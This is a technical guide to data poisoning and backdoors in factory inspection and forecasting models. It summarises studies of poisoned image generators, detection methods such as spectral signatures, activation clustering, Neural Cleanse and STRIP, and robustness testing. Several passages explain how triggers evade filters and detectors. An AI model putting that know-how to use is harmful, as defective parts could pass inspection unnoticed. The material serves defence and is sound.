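| How the attacker made the generator | Test images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, trigger on the whole class | Small photographs | 63% to 99.6% | 94.2% to 94.4% |
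| Trained from scratch, trigger on half the class | Small photographs | 14% to 76% | 94.2% to 94.6% |
| Trained from scratch, trigger on the whole class | Larger photographs | 52% and 67% | 85.6% and 84.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, tuned with special methods | Larger photographs | 47% and 64% | 85.2% and 84.8% |

Simply tuning Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator, on triggered images gave the attack a success rate of only 2.5%. The loss of fine detail that softens the grain of metal also tends to erase a faint trigger. The attackers therefore had to design triggers and training methods that survived this loss, and coarse patterns survived best.

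A plant could not detect this attack by measuring accuracy on clean images. On the larger photographs, a classifier trained without synthetic pictures reached 82.4%, and those trained with pictures from the tampered Stable Diffusion reached about 85%. A plant that compared different ratios of synthetic to real pictures, as the section on synthetic defects recommends, would conclude that the generator was useful. Pictures from an untampered version gave 86.5%, but the plant would not have that figure. The attack also worked when the classifier had only five real images per class and 800 synthetic ones, conditions close to those of a plant with very few cracked parts.

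The trigger could be weaker in a factory, because plants usually tune the generator on their own photographs first, whereas Lu and colleagues' victim used it as downloaded. The effect also depends on which class of pictures contains the trigger, because the detector learns to link the two. A generator that makes only defects would teach the detector to reject good parts that carry the trigger, which is costly but easy to notice. For the detector to pass cracked parts, the trigger has to appear in pictures labelled OK. This could happen if engineers ask the generator to repaint areas of sound metal, the remedy described earlier for telltale editing traces. They could repaint with a different generator, but then the traces in OK pictures would no longer match those in defect pictures.

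In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who publishes a diffusion model for one sensitive task on a public model site. The model works normally for most classes, but for one class, at a rate the attacker sets, it produces a picture from a different class with a small patch added. A classifier trained on these images learns to associate the patch with the wrong label. They tested the attack on small photographs and on two collections of traffic signs, one with 40 classes of Canadian and US signs, and report high attack success rates in the resulting classifiers. The attack also works when the generator fills only a masked area of a photograph, which is how factories often add synthetic defects.

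An inspector could recognise mislabelled pictures, although a small random review may miss every one. Lu and colleagues' attack leaves no wrong labels to find, so an inspector would have to spot the trigger, using the methods in the next section.

### Experiments and real attacks

All the attacks described here are experiments, not factory incidents. One documented real attack used one of the same channels but did not involve training data. According to *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, researchers at HiddenLayer reported in May 2026 that a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contained a program for stealing information. The repository had ranked first among the site's trending entries. Scanning downloads and refusing file formats that can run code help against such a program but not against a poisoned generator, whose file may contain only ordinary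 parameters.

Incident reports are also a poor guide to how often anyone poisons factory models. If a defective part passed inspection because it carried an attacker's trigger, the plant would probably record it as an ordinary missed defect.

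## Searching the data and the model for hidden triggers

An ordinary test set cannot reveal a backdoor, because none of its images contain the trigger. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) added 600 poisoned images to the training set of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was right on 98.86% of ordinary digits, but it gave the attacker's answer on 99.86% of digits with the trigger, a small square in one corner.

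Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A black-and-white pattern of 4 by 4 pixels can take 65,536 forms and occupy 61,009 positions on one of the example plant's 250-by-250-pixel patches, or about 4 billion combinations for that size alone. Engineers therefore look for the trigger's side effects in the training data or in the behaviour of the finished model.

### Spectral signatures

A trigger that reliably predicts a label tends to gain a strong influence on the features that a network computes from each image, even if it covers a single pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find poisoned images:

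1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all images with one label and record their features r_i from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average r̄ from each, so that the features are centred on zero.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, ((r_i − r̄) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images expected.
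7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining images.

Suppose ten images are labeled OK, two of them are poisoned, and the network has only two features. The average feature values of the ten images are (2, 2). The squared distances from this average add up to 44 along the first feature and 16 along the second, and the cross terms cancel, so the main direction is the first feature.

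| Images | Features | First feature after centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (0, 1), (0, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| Four clean | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, 4) | −1 | 1 |
| Two clean | (2, 1), (2, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Two poisoned | (6, 1), (6, 3) | 4 | 16 |

An engineer who expects at most two poisoned images removes three, which gets rid of both poisoned images and one clean one.

Suppose that two of the clean images show good castings with an unusual finish, so that (1, 0) and (1, 4) become (1, −4) and (1, 8). The average stays the same, but the squared distances along the second feature now add up to 80, so that feature becomes the main direction. The images of the two unusual castings each score 36, and every other image, including the poisoned ones, scores 1. The filter deletes those two clean images and picks a third to delete by chance.

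The method therefore depends on poisoned features lying far from clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the squared distance between the two group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The proof requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 35σ apart when 0.5% are. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a few poisoned images are harder to find than many.

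In eight of their main tests on small photographs, Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. One pass removed all 250 in four of the tests and left 57 in the worst. After retraining, the trigger worked at most 0.8 percentage points more often than on a network trained only on clean data. The worst test also had the weakest backdoor, which worked 74% of the time before cleaning, so its trigger may have had less influence on the features. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels.

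A filter can miss poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave a filter the class that contained 100 such images among 800 and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes the filter found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. There was little separation between the features of the poisoned and clean images.

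### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the same kind of features, taken from the last hidden layer. They compress these to ten numbers per image and split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The idea is that a network recognises a genuine member of a class by that class's features, but a poisoned one by the trigger and the features of its original class.

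K-means always returns two clusters, even from clean data, so somebody has to judge them. Chen and colleagues tried several ways:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned images formed a small cluster of their own.
- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters separate. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
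- Train a new model without one cluster and have it classify the missing images. It should give clean images their stored label and poisoned images their original class.
- Show a person a mosaic or an average of the images in each cluster.

Retraining was the most reliable test in the experiments, and clustering found nearly all the poisoned images. But in those experiments, about a tenth or more of the attacked class was poisoned. If only 50 of 10,000 images are poisoned, k-means may separate the second supplier's dull castings from the rest instead of isolating the poisoned images, and the smaller cluster would look suspicious if judged by size alone.

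Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a related clustering method could not separate images with a one-pixel trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many entirely clean sets had higher silhouette scores than sets containing triggered images. This test was unusually hard because the triggers exploited weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned, but the false alarms on clean data are a problem for any user.

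### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

If a plant buys a finished model, it may have no training data to search. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, work from the model and a set of correctly labelled images. An optimisation program looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that turn each image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and make the model assign images of all other classes to one chosen class. It keeps the mask as small as possible, then repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger.

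This assumes that most classes have no backdoor, but an inspection model with only OK and NOK classes gives just two pattern sizes to compare. These should differ even in a model without a backdoor. A thin dark line is enough to make a good housing look scratched, and the model is right to reject it. Making every defective housing look good should take a pattern large enough to cover the defects. A small pattern that makes all kinds of defective parts pass is therefore suspicious, especially if a model trained on trusted data needs a much larger one.

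The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in the image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods miss triggers that change an image's style. They would probably miss the blur trigger described earlier for the same reason. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many classical filters and reconstruction tools work against reusable patches but work poorly against triggers that differ for every input.

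Once engineers have found a backdoor, they can try to repair the model. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) compared 16 repair methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. Results varied considerably between settings, and most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones. If a plant still has protected original data, training a new model on it is safer than repairing the old one.

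### Blending inputs while the model runs

STRIP, the method from Gao and colleagues' digit experiment, checks each input during use. It blends the incoming image with many others from a clean collection and compares the model's predictions for the blends. Predictions vary when an ordinary 8 is blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but an 8 with the trigger gives the attacker's answer each time. STRIP measures this variety as entropy, which is zero if every prediction is the same and certain, and raises an alarm when the entropy is too low. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall.

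On the example plant's 20,000 parts a day, that setting would flag about 200 parts without a trigger. The original method would probably flag far more, because a good housing blended with other good housings still looks good, so the predictions stay at OK even with no trigger present. Engineers could instead blend the image of each part that the model passes with images of badly damaged parts. An uncompromised model should then reject most of the blends, unless blending has made the damage too faint to see.

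STRIP also relies on the trigger working on any input. An attacker can train a backdoor that responds only when the trigger appears on one supplier's castings, and blending those images with images of other parts may then disrupt the effect that STRIP detects.

### Anomaly detectors and object detectors

An anomaly detector has no classes to compare, so Neural Cleanse has no second class to test and STRIP has no class predictions to count. Spectral signatures could treat the normal pool as a single class, but training includes no competing label for a trigger to predict, so the network is unlikely to amplify the trigger. The main direction of variation may instead reflect differences between suppliers. Engineers can adapt Neural Cleanse's reconstruction search by looking for the smallest pattern that brings a set of known defects below the alarm threshold. This requires real defects, and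 a result from one defect type is weak evidence about another.

A plant could also use its existing anomaly detector to search training images for triggers, but the detector may miss them if the images vary widely. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested PatchCore and two other industrial detectors at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They put a coloured patch of 25 by 25 pixels at a random place in images of 320 by 320. On everyday photographs, the detectors had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The team suggests that a small memory bank cannot represent such varied scenes, so the detectors may do better on a production line, where pictures look alike.

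Their own method uses an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs. It rebuilds each image, averages the error over every 25-by-25-pixel square, and compares the largest average with those from clean images. The AUROC was 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs and 0.941 on images of military vehicles. The vehicle test needed only 99 clean images for the comparison, few enough to check by hand.

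Small patches were much harder to find. With the same settings, the AUROC fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for those 10 pixels wide. If the plant shrinks a 2,000-pixel photograph to 320 pixels, a mark 60 pixels wide becomes about 10 pixels wide. A bright scratch may also be as hard to reconstruct as a trigger, so the method could flag images of defects that the plant wants to keep.

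The attack in that study was not very practical. Its highest success rate was 52%, with 40% of the training images poisoned. The detector's F1 on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, so ordinary testing would have exposed the attack.

### Short windows and several sensor channels

Poisoned samples are harder to filter out for forecasting models. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences to forecasts that use 12 past readings to predict the next 12. The attacker changed 30% of the channels, so most of each poisoned window was still clean and its average features looked normal. Windows also overlap, which makes poisoned and clean samples harder to separate. If windows of 24 readings start one reading apart, a single altered reading appears in 24 of them. STRIP had an AUROC between 0.300 and 0.518, and on traffic data it raised the time for 200 forecasts from 2.5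 to 278 seconds.

TimeGuard, their own defence, checks each channel separately during training. Training starts on about a fifth of the windows or fewer, chosen by two tests. One test trains a model to reconstruct the past from the future, because the attacker's pattern is built to work only forwards. The other gives priority to windows that differ from their neighbours, because poisoned windows tend to closely resemble each other. Training then adds more windows, up to half of the data.

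The table gives average results for three forecasting models under BackTime, the strongest attack in the study. The last column is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen pattern, so a higher value is better. Unlike TimeGuard, PDB, the best earlier defence, needs verified clean data.

| Data | Defence | Error on clean inputs | Distance from the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
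| Road traffic | None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Road traffic | Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Road traffic | PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| Road traffic | TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Electricity transformers | None | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Electricity transformers | PDB | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| Electricity transformers | TimeGuard | 1.27 | 1.44 |

On the transformer data, which come closest to a factory's, TimeGuard was barely better than PDB and raised the clean error by 14%. A large distance shows that the attack missed its target, but the forecast may still be wrong. When the attacker designed the poison to pass both tests, the distance on traffic data fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still twice the 15.3 without a defence. Training took 1.58 times as long.

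Preferring unusual windows may work well for rare faults, but a motor at constant speed produces thousands of nearly identical healthy windows. Engineers should check that enough of these remain in the training data.

### What a list of suspects contains

Suppose 50 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. The number of suspects is

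0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 9,950 = 47.5 + 497.5 = 545.

About 48 of the 545 flagged images are poisoned, or one in eleven. The same filter would flag 500 images in an unpoisoned set, so a long list of flagged images is not evidence of an attack.

Deleting all the suspect images would remove 5% of the clean ones, but those could include most of the pictures of a rare defect. If the set contains 40 pictures of cracks, a random 5% loss would remove two, while a filter that treats cracks as outliers might remove 30. The new model could then miss cracks as often as if an attacker had deleted the pictures. Spectral signatures can remove even more when classes differ in size. With an upper limit of 50 poisoned images, the published procedure removes 75 from every class, more than the 40 in the crack class.

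The plant should quarantine the suspect images and look at their records first. Suppose one labelling contractor supplied 500 of the images, including all 50 poisoned ones. The filter would have flagged about 70 of the contractor's images, or 14%, compared with 5% of everyone else's. That difference would justify checking all 500, which should also find the two or three poisoned images that the filter missed.

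An inspector can then label the suspect images without seeing the stored labels. At a minute each, 545 images take about nine hours. This check exposes false labels but not poisoned images with correct labels, so a program should also compare each file with the camera's protected original. If the plant still has the part, someone can photograph it again. Images of confirmed cracks go back into the training set.

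A second filter can shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would leave about 70 suspects, 45 of them poisoned. Filters that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use different ones. After cleaning, engineers should train a model on the remaining data and compare its miss rate for every defect type with that of a model trained on all the data.

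### Mixing images as a defence

Augmentation can weaken a backdoor even if nobody finds the poisoned images. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put 4-by-4-pixel patches on small photographs of one class and trained networks with CutMix, the cut-and-paste method described earlier, or mixup, which averages whole pictures. They averaged the results over 20 runs. Filtering was impossible when every image in the class had the patch, because the class had no clean images left.

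| Defence | Backdoor success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 85.0% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| CutMix | 14.1% | 94.2% | 7.0% | 95.1% |
| Mixup | 99.8% | 85.3% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| Spectral signatures | – | – | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Activation clustering | – | – | 44.0% | 89.4% |

CutMix often produces pieces of the attacked class without the patch, so the network has to learn what the class itself looks like. Mixup leaves the whole patch in every blend, though fainter. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the group's shorter first version, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 36%, averaged over four runs.

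Mixing images is less effective against other attacks. For an attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen image, the success rate fell from 90% without mixing to 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. When the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation, the rate was 60% with CutMix and about 72% with mixup. CutMix seems to work better against this informed attacker than against the uninformed one, but with 20 runs the difference between 75% and 60% is only three successes.

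Seven of the nine well-known attacks that Dunnett and colleagues list spread the trigger over much of the image, so a pasted rectangle would leave part of it in place. The success against 4-by-4 patches is therefore weak evidence that CutMix would stop those attacks. Tampered augmentation code can even use CutMix to plant a backdoor, as the previous section described.

In inspection, CutMix also mislabels small defects, because it divides labels by area. Mixing only good parts would keep the labels true, but it would remove most of the protection, because the trigger would never appear beside a defect labelled NOK. If inspectors have outlined the defects, software can label each mixed picture NOK whenever enough of an outlined defect remains visible. The model then learns from triggers pasted next to real scratches that the trigger does not make a part good. Outlines don't help with a cracked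 part that an attacker has labelled OK, because nobody has outlined its crack. The plant therefore still has to check the labels.

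## Testing what the model relies on and how it takes a changed line

A model can learn a wrong rule even if nobody has planted one. Suppose the example plant photographs good housings on the line and defective ones at a bench with a slightly warmer lamp. A supervised detector can then separate the two groups by colour and learn nothing about scratches. On the line, a scratched housing has the same colour as a good one, so the detector passes it.

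A model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gives a right answer for a wrong reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for unintended gestures from its trainer or other people. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) had already described such behaviour in machine learning.

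Testing on held-out photographs from the same session cannot reveal the effect. Even if engineers split the data by physical unit, the test photographs of defective housings also come from the bench, so the model can still label them by their warmer colour. The score drops only when that colour difference disappears or changes, which may first happen on the production line.

An anomaly detector can also be right for the wrong reason, because it may respond to any difference from the normal pool, whether or not that difference matters.

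### The resizing experiment

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested this on MVTec AD in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work. Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores a new picture by roughly its squared pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest pictures of good parts. They kept the five of 15 product types on which it worked well (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), where its average F1 was 0.92 and its miss rate 4%.

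The researchers then used an explanation method to divide each anomaly score among the pixels. Most of the score went to the real defect, but some went to the background. They also divided the scores by frequency, from broad areas of light and shade to the finest detail, and found that the background's share came mostly from fine detail. Wood stripes, specks on pills and single toothbrush hairs raised the score, although they rarely indicate a defect.

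To see whether this mattered, the researchers changed only the software that shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method fills each pixel of the small picture by copying a single pixel from the full-size one, so speckle survives. The new method uses antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother picture. Image quality improved, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the miss rate rose to 26%.

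A simplified example shows how a better picture can hide a defect. Take a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 in all. A scratch changes 50 pixels by 0.6 each, and harmless fine detail changes every pixel by 0.02. Their contributions to the squared distance are

50 × 0.6² = 18 and 50,176 × 0.02² ≈ 20.

A good part scores 20 and a scratched one 38, so a threshold of 25 separates them. If antialiasing halves the fine detail, that detail's contribution to the score drops to 5. The scratched part then scores 23 and passes, though the scratch is as visible as before.

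At the example plant, the measured change would raise the number of missed defects from 4 a day to 26. Because antialiasing generally lowered the scores, the station would probably also reject fewer good parts, so staff might mistake the software update for an improvement.

In the simplified example, lowering the threshold to 15 would solve the problem. Real antialiasing also weakens thin defects, so a new threshold may recover only part of the loss. The published figures do not separate the effect of this weakening from the effect of the old threshold.

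The table gives the average F1 for three versions of D2Neighbors and for PatchCore. It also shows a repair that blurred every picture with an 11-by-11-pixel filter, both before training and during use.

| Detector | Original resizing | Antialiasing | Blur, original resizing | Blur, antialiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
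| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Raising differences to a higher power shifts weight from many small differences to a few large ones. In the simplified example, fine detail makes up 97% of the score with plain differences, 53% with squares and 0.1% with fourth powers. The measured losses follow the same order, though real pictures don't match the example as neatly.

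PatchCore's loss was smaller and came mostly from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that antialiasing made the thin bent hairs that mark a defective brush too faint for PatchCore's pretrained network to detect. On the other four products, F1 fell by between 0.01 and 0.04.

The products were chosen because D2Neighbors did well on them, which probably inflated its original score a little. This inflation cannot explain the 0.12 fall in its score, because the blurred version scored 0.93 on the same products after the change.

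Blurring is an easy repair, but it is specific to this problem. The researchers already knew that fine detail was the weakness, and they tested the blur against a change that removes fine detail. Blurring may not help when a lamp dims. It could also erase thin cracks, which shrinking the picture already makes fainter. When the example plant's 2,000-pixel photographs are shrunk to 224 pixels, the filter spans about 98 pixels of the original.

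### Explanation maps

An explanation map colours each part of a picture by its contribution to the model's output. Some methods work backwards through the model and divide the output score among the pixels, as in the resizing experiment. Others cover one piece of the picture at a time and record how much the output changes.

Engineers usually look at maps only after an error. They should also check correct decisions, because a model that is right for the wrong reason has not made an error yet. In their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues measured this with a Clever Hans score:

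detection accuracy − explanation accuracy.

Detection accuracy is the AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the similarity, from 0 to 100%, between the explanation map and a person's outline of the defect. On toothbrushes, one network had an AUROC of 96.4% but a similarity of only 20.4%, and the difference between them is its Clever Hans score of 76.0. An autoencoder correctly flagged a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, but the map highlighted fine details near the edge. Another model flagged an open zipper because of the border between the fabric and the white background.

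Maps can also reveal behavior carried over from a pretrained model. Kauffmann and colleagues' later study found that CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures with captions, responded strongly to printed text. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight types of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the researchers added a logo like those on the garbage trucks to every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%, and more than half of the errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Removing a few internal features that responded to text restored accuracy to 85.0%. A factory model built on such a network might respond to a supplier's printed label in the same way.

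For the example plant, a reasonable sample would be 40 correctly rejected parts, 40 correctly passed parts and all the errors. An inspector outlines each defect before seeing the map, and a program calculates the share of the map's weight inside the outline. If much of the weight falls outside, engineers should find out what is there. A frequency split is worth adding for models trained on synthetic defects, since generators can leave traces in fine image detail.

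A poor match does not prove that the model is wrong. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* points out that the explanation method may be at fault. A model may also need only one end of a scratch to recognise it. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* describes a weakness of covering parts of a picture. A picture with a grey box may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's reaction to it may mean little.

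A model can be unsafe even with a good match. D2Neighbors put most of its weight on the defects and still missed 26% of them after the change. Engineers also cannot detect a backdoor from a map of a picture without a trigger. They should therefore use maps to form suspicions and then test those directly. If the model puts its weight on the background, they can photograph the same parts on a different background and see whether the decisions change.

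### Simulated and real changes in inspection

Software can imitate many changes with almost no effort, but the results may differ from those of real changes. Baitieva and colleagues tested both. They applied simulated noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and perspective changes to pictures from 12 product categories. For real changes, they used AeBAD, a collection of aero-engine blade photographs taken with different lighting, backgrounds and camera angles. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pictures that show defects.

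| Detector | 12 categories, unchanged | Software changes | Blades, unchanged | Blades, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| RD4AD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| GLASS | 86.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

The simulated changes reduced RD4AD's performance to chance, while the real ones lowered its score by less than four points. PatchCore ranked first under simulated changes but third under real ones. The same researchers created MMR and the blade collection, which may partly explain MMR's lead on the blades. The two halves of the table also cover different products, so the results show that a simulated test can mislead, but not that real changes are always milder.

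Milder simulated changes have smaller effects. *MRAD* (2026) reports that its detector stayed reasonably robust when brightness changed by 15% and the images had slight noise. Changing the background can have a larger effect. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points, and their ranking sometimes changed.

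Comparing scores from two benchmarks is a poor way to measure the effect of changed conditions. *SPARC* (2026) quotes an AUROC of 99.1% for PatchCore on MVTec AD and 71.0% on the blades, but warns that the benchmarks also differ in products, defects and difficulty. Baitieva and colleagues' figures support the warning, since PatchCore reached only 71.9% on blades photographed under unchanged conditions.

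MVTec AD 2 allows a cleaner comparison. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because the best detectors on older benchmarks often differed by less than a point. It has more than 8,000 pictures of eight products, including transparent vials, shiny cans and overlapping wall plugs. MVTec, the company behind it, photographed the same test scenes under regular lighting and again under varied lighting. Only the company's server has the answers for these pictures, so nobody outside can tune a detector to those answers.

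*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, May 2026) reports its results as F1 calculated over pixels, which measures how accurately defects are outlined but gives little indication of how many defective parts a plant would miss.

| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| RoBiS | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% |
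| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The newer detectors lost two to five points, while EfficientAD lost almost half its score. PatchCore's score was already so low that it could barely fall, so its tiny loss isn't evidence of robustness. The mixed set also contains some familiar lighting, so it probably understates the effect of unfamiliar lighting.

SuperADD's results differed widely between products, which its average does not show. Its score fell only from 64.4% to 63.5% on vials, but from 26.4% to 18.4% on wall plugs and from 11.6% to 0.4% on cans.

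The direction of a change also matters. *Reproducing INP-Former* (November 2026) split the results of two versions of one detector by lighting. Underexposure lowered the AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 points, whereas overexposure raised it by about one point. These figures are rough because each product had only 15 defective and 4 to 12 good pictures per condition. With four good pictures, there are only 60 pairs of a defective and a good picture, and ranking one pair in the wrong order lowers the product's AUROC by 1.7 points.

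### Five changes to a working motor

Sensor models have the same problem. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* includes systems that rely on the noise of a particular sensor, a clue that disappears when the sensor is replaced.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) made physical changes to a fan motor in a Greek fibre plant during scheduled production stops. They had already trained four networks to classify the motor's condition as normal, bearing fault, unbalanced impeller or cracked support. The networks received seven values every minute: four measures of vibration, plus speed, temperature and current. The table shows the most frequent classification from the network that performed best on the altered motor.

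| Physical change | Most frequent answer | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned 15° | Normal | 50.4% |
| Motor foot loosened | Cracked support | 66.9% |
| Bearing fitted off-centre on a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Small magnet attached to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% |

To summarise such results, the researchers propose a Mean Confusion Impact Index. If C_ij is the share of predictions that assign change i to class j, then

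MCII = (1/n) Σ max_j C_ij.

For the five changes above, the index is (50.4 + 66.9 + 68.7 + 61.2 + 89.3) / 5 = 67.3%. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues interpret it as the average confidence of wrong classifications. But the formula uses shares of predictions, and a network can predict the same class every time with low confidence.

Some sensible answers also count as confusion in the index. A magnet on the impeller does unbalance it, so the 89.3% that raises the index most is arguably a correct diagnosis. "Normal" is also the right answer for a healthy motor whose sensor has moved. The other half of the moved-sensor predictions are worrying because they were of nonexistent faults, mostly a cracked support (35.8%). The results for the badly fitted bearing are also worrying, because the model usually classified it as normal. A plant should count these false alarms and misses separately.

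The researchers then kept the network's internal features and trained a new classifier on labelled recordings of both real faults and the five changes. The best version reached 96.5% accuracy. However, they apparently made each change only once, on one motor, so the training and test recordings of a change came from the same intervention. The result shows that a model can learn to recognise changes it was trained on, but it is weak evidence that the model would recognise a loose bolt on another motor or a sixth kind of change.

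### A graded test for the plant

The engineers start by listing the changes that the line is likely to see, with help from the maintenance staff. They then produce each one in steps:

| Change | How to produce it | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp ageing | Dim the lamp | 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60% brightness |
| Lens dirt | Put dusty glass in front of the lens | Clean, light, medium and heavy dust |
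| New camera | Fit another camera, or change exposure and resizing | One setting at a time |
| New supplier | Inspect good and defective parts from that supplier | From the shiniest finish to the dullest |
| Line speed | Run the conveyor faster | 100, 110 and 120% |
| Motor load | Load the conveyor | 25, 50, 75 and 100% |
| Sensor remounting | Refit the sensor in place, then move it | 0, 2, 5 and 10 mm |

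Before the first run, the plant sets limits for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If it waits until the results are in, people who want to start production can easily call a bad result acceptable. The model's decision threshold must stay fixed during the test, because nobody will adjust it on the line as the lamp slowly fades.

Suppose the limits are a 15% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and the engineers photograph the same 100 defective and 1,000 good housings at every lamp setting.

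| Lamp brightness | Defects missed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 |
| 80% | 12 | 14 |
| 70% | 19 | 13 |
| 60% | 35 | 9 |
| 100% again | 11 | 10 |

The model stays within both limits down to 80% brightness, so the plant should replace the lamp before it gets any dimmer. At 60%, the false-alarm rate is lower than with a new lamp, so anyone who tracked only rejected good parts would miss the problem. The final return to full brightness shows how much the count varies at the same brightness, in this case by one part. With 12 misses in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence, so a plant that must stay below 15% needs to test more defective parts or use a brighter lamp.

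Repeating the test with the threshold reset at each step shows whether a new threshold is enough. If the miss rate at 70% falls back to 11%, the model can still detect the defects. If it stays at 19%, the plant needs better light or new training data.

Real defective parts wear out with handling, and some changes are hard to produce, so engineers can first search for weak points in software, for example by dimming or blurring every archived photograph overnight. One test in *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) alters only the good pictures, which isolates false alarms, and another alters both good and defective ones. A plant needs the second kind to measure its miss rate. The plant should then repeat the worst cases with real lamps and lenses, because simulated changes often fail to capture real variation in lighting, position and background, according to *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025).

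Augmentation can make the test too easy, for the same reason that altered copies don't belong in an ordinary test set. Roming and colleagues multiplied the brightness of their training pictures by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes software dimming of 10 or 20% a poor test because the model has already trained on similar changes. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) treats this overlap between training and test changes as a form of leakage and also reports results for a version trained without it. The plant can reserve at least one kind of change, such as the dusty glass, for testing only.

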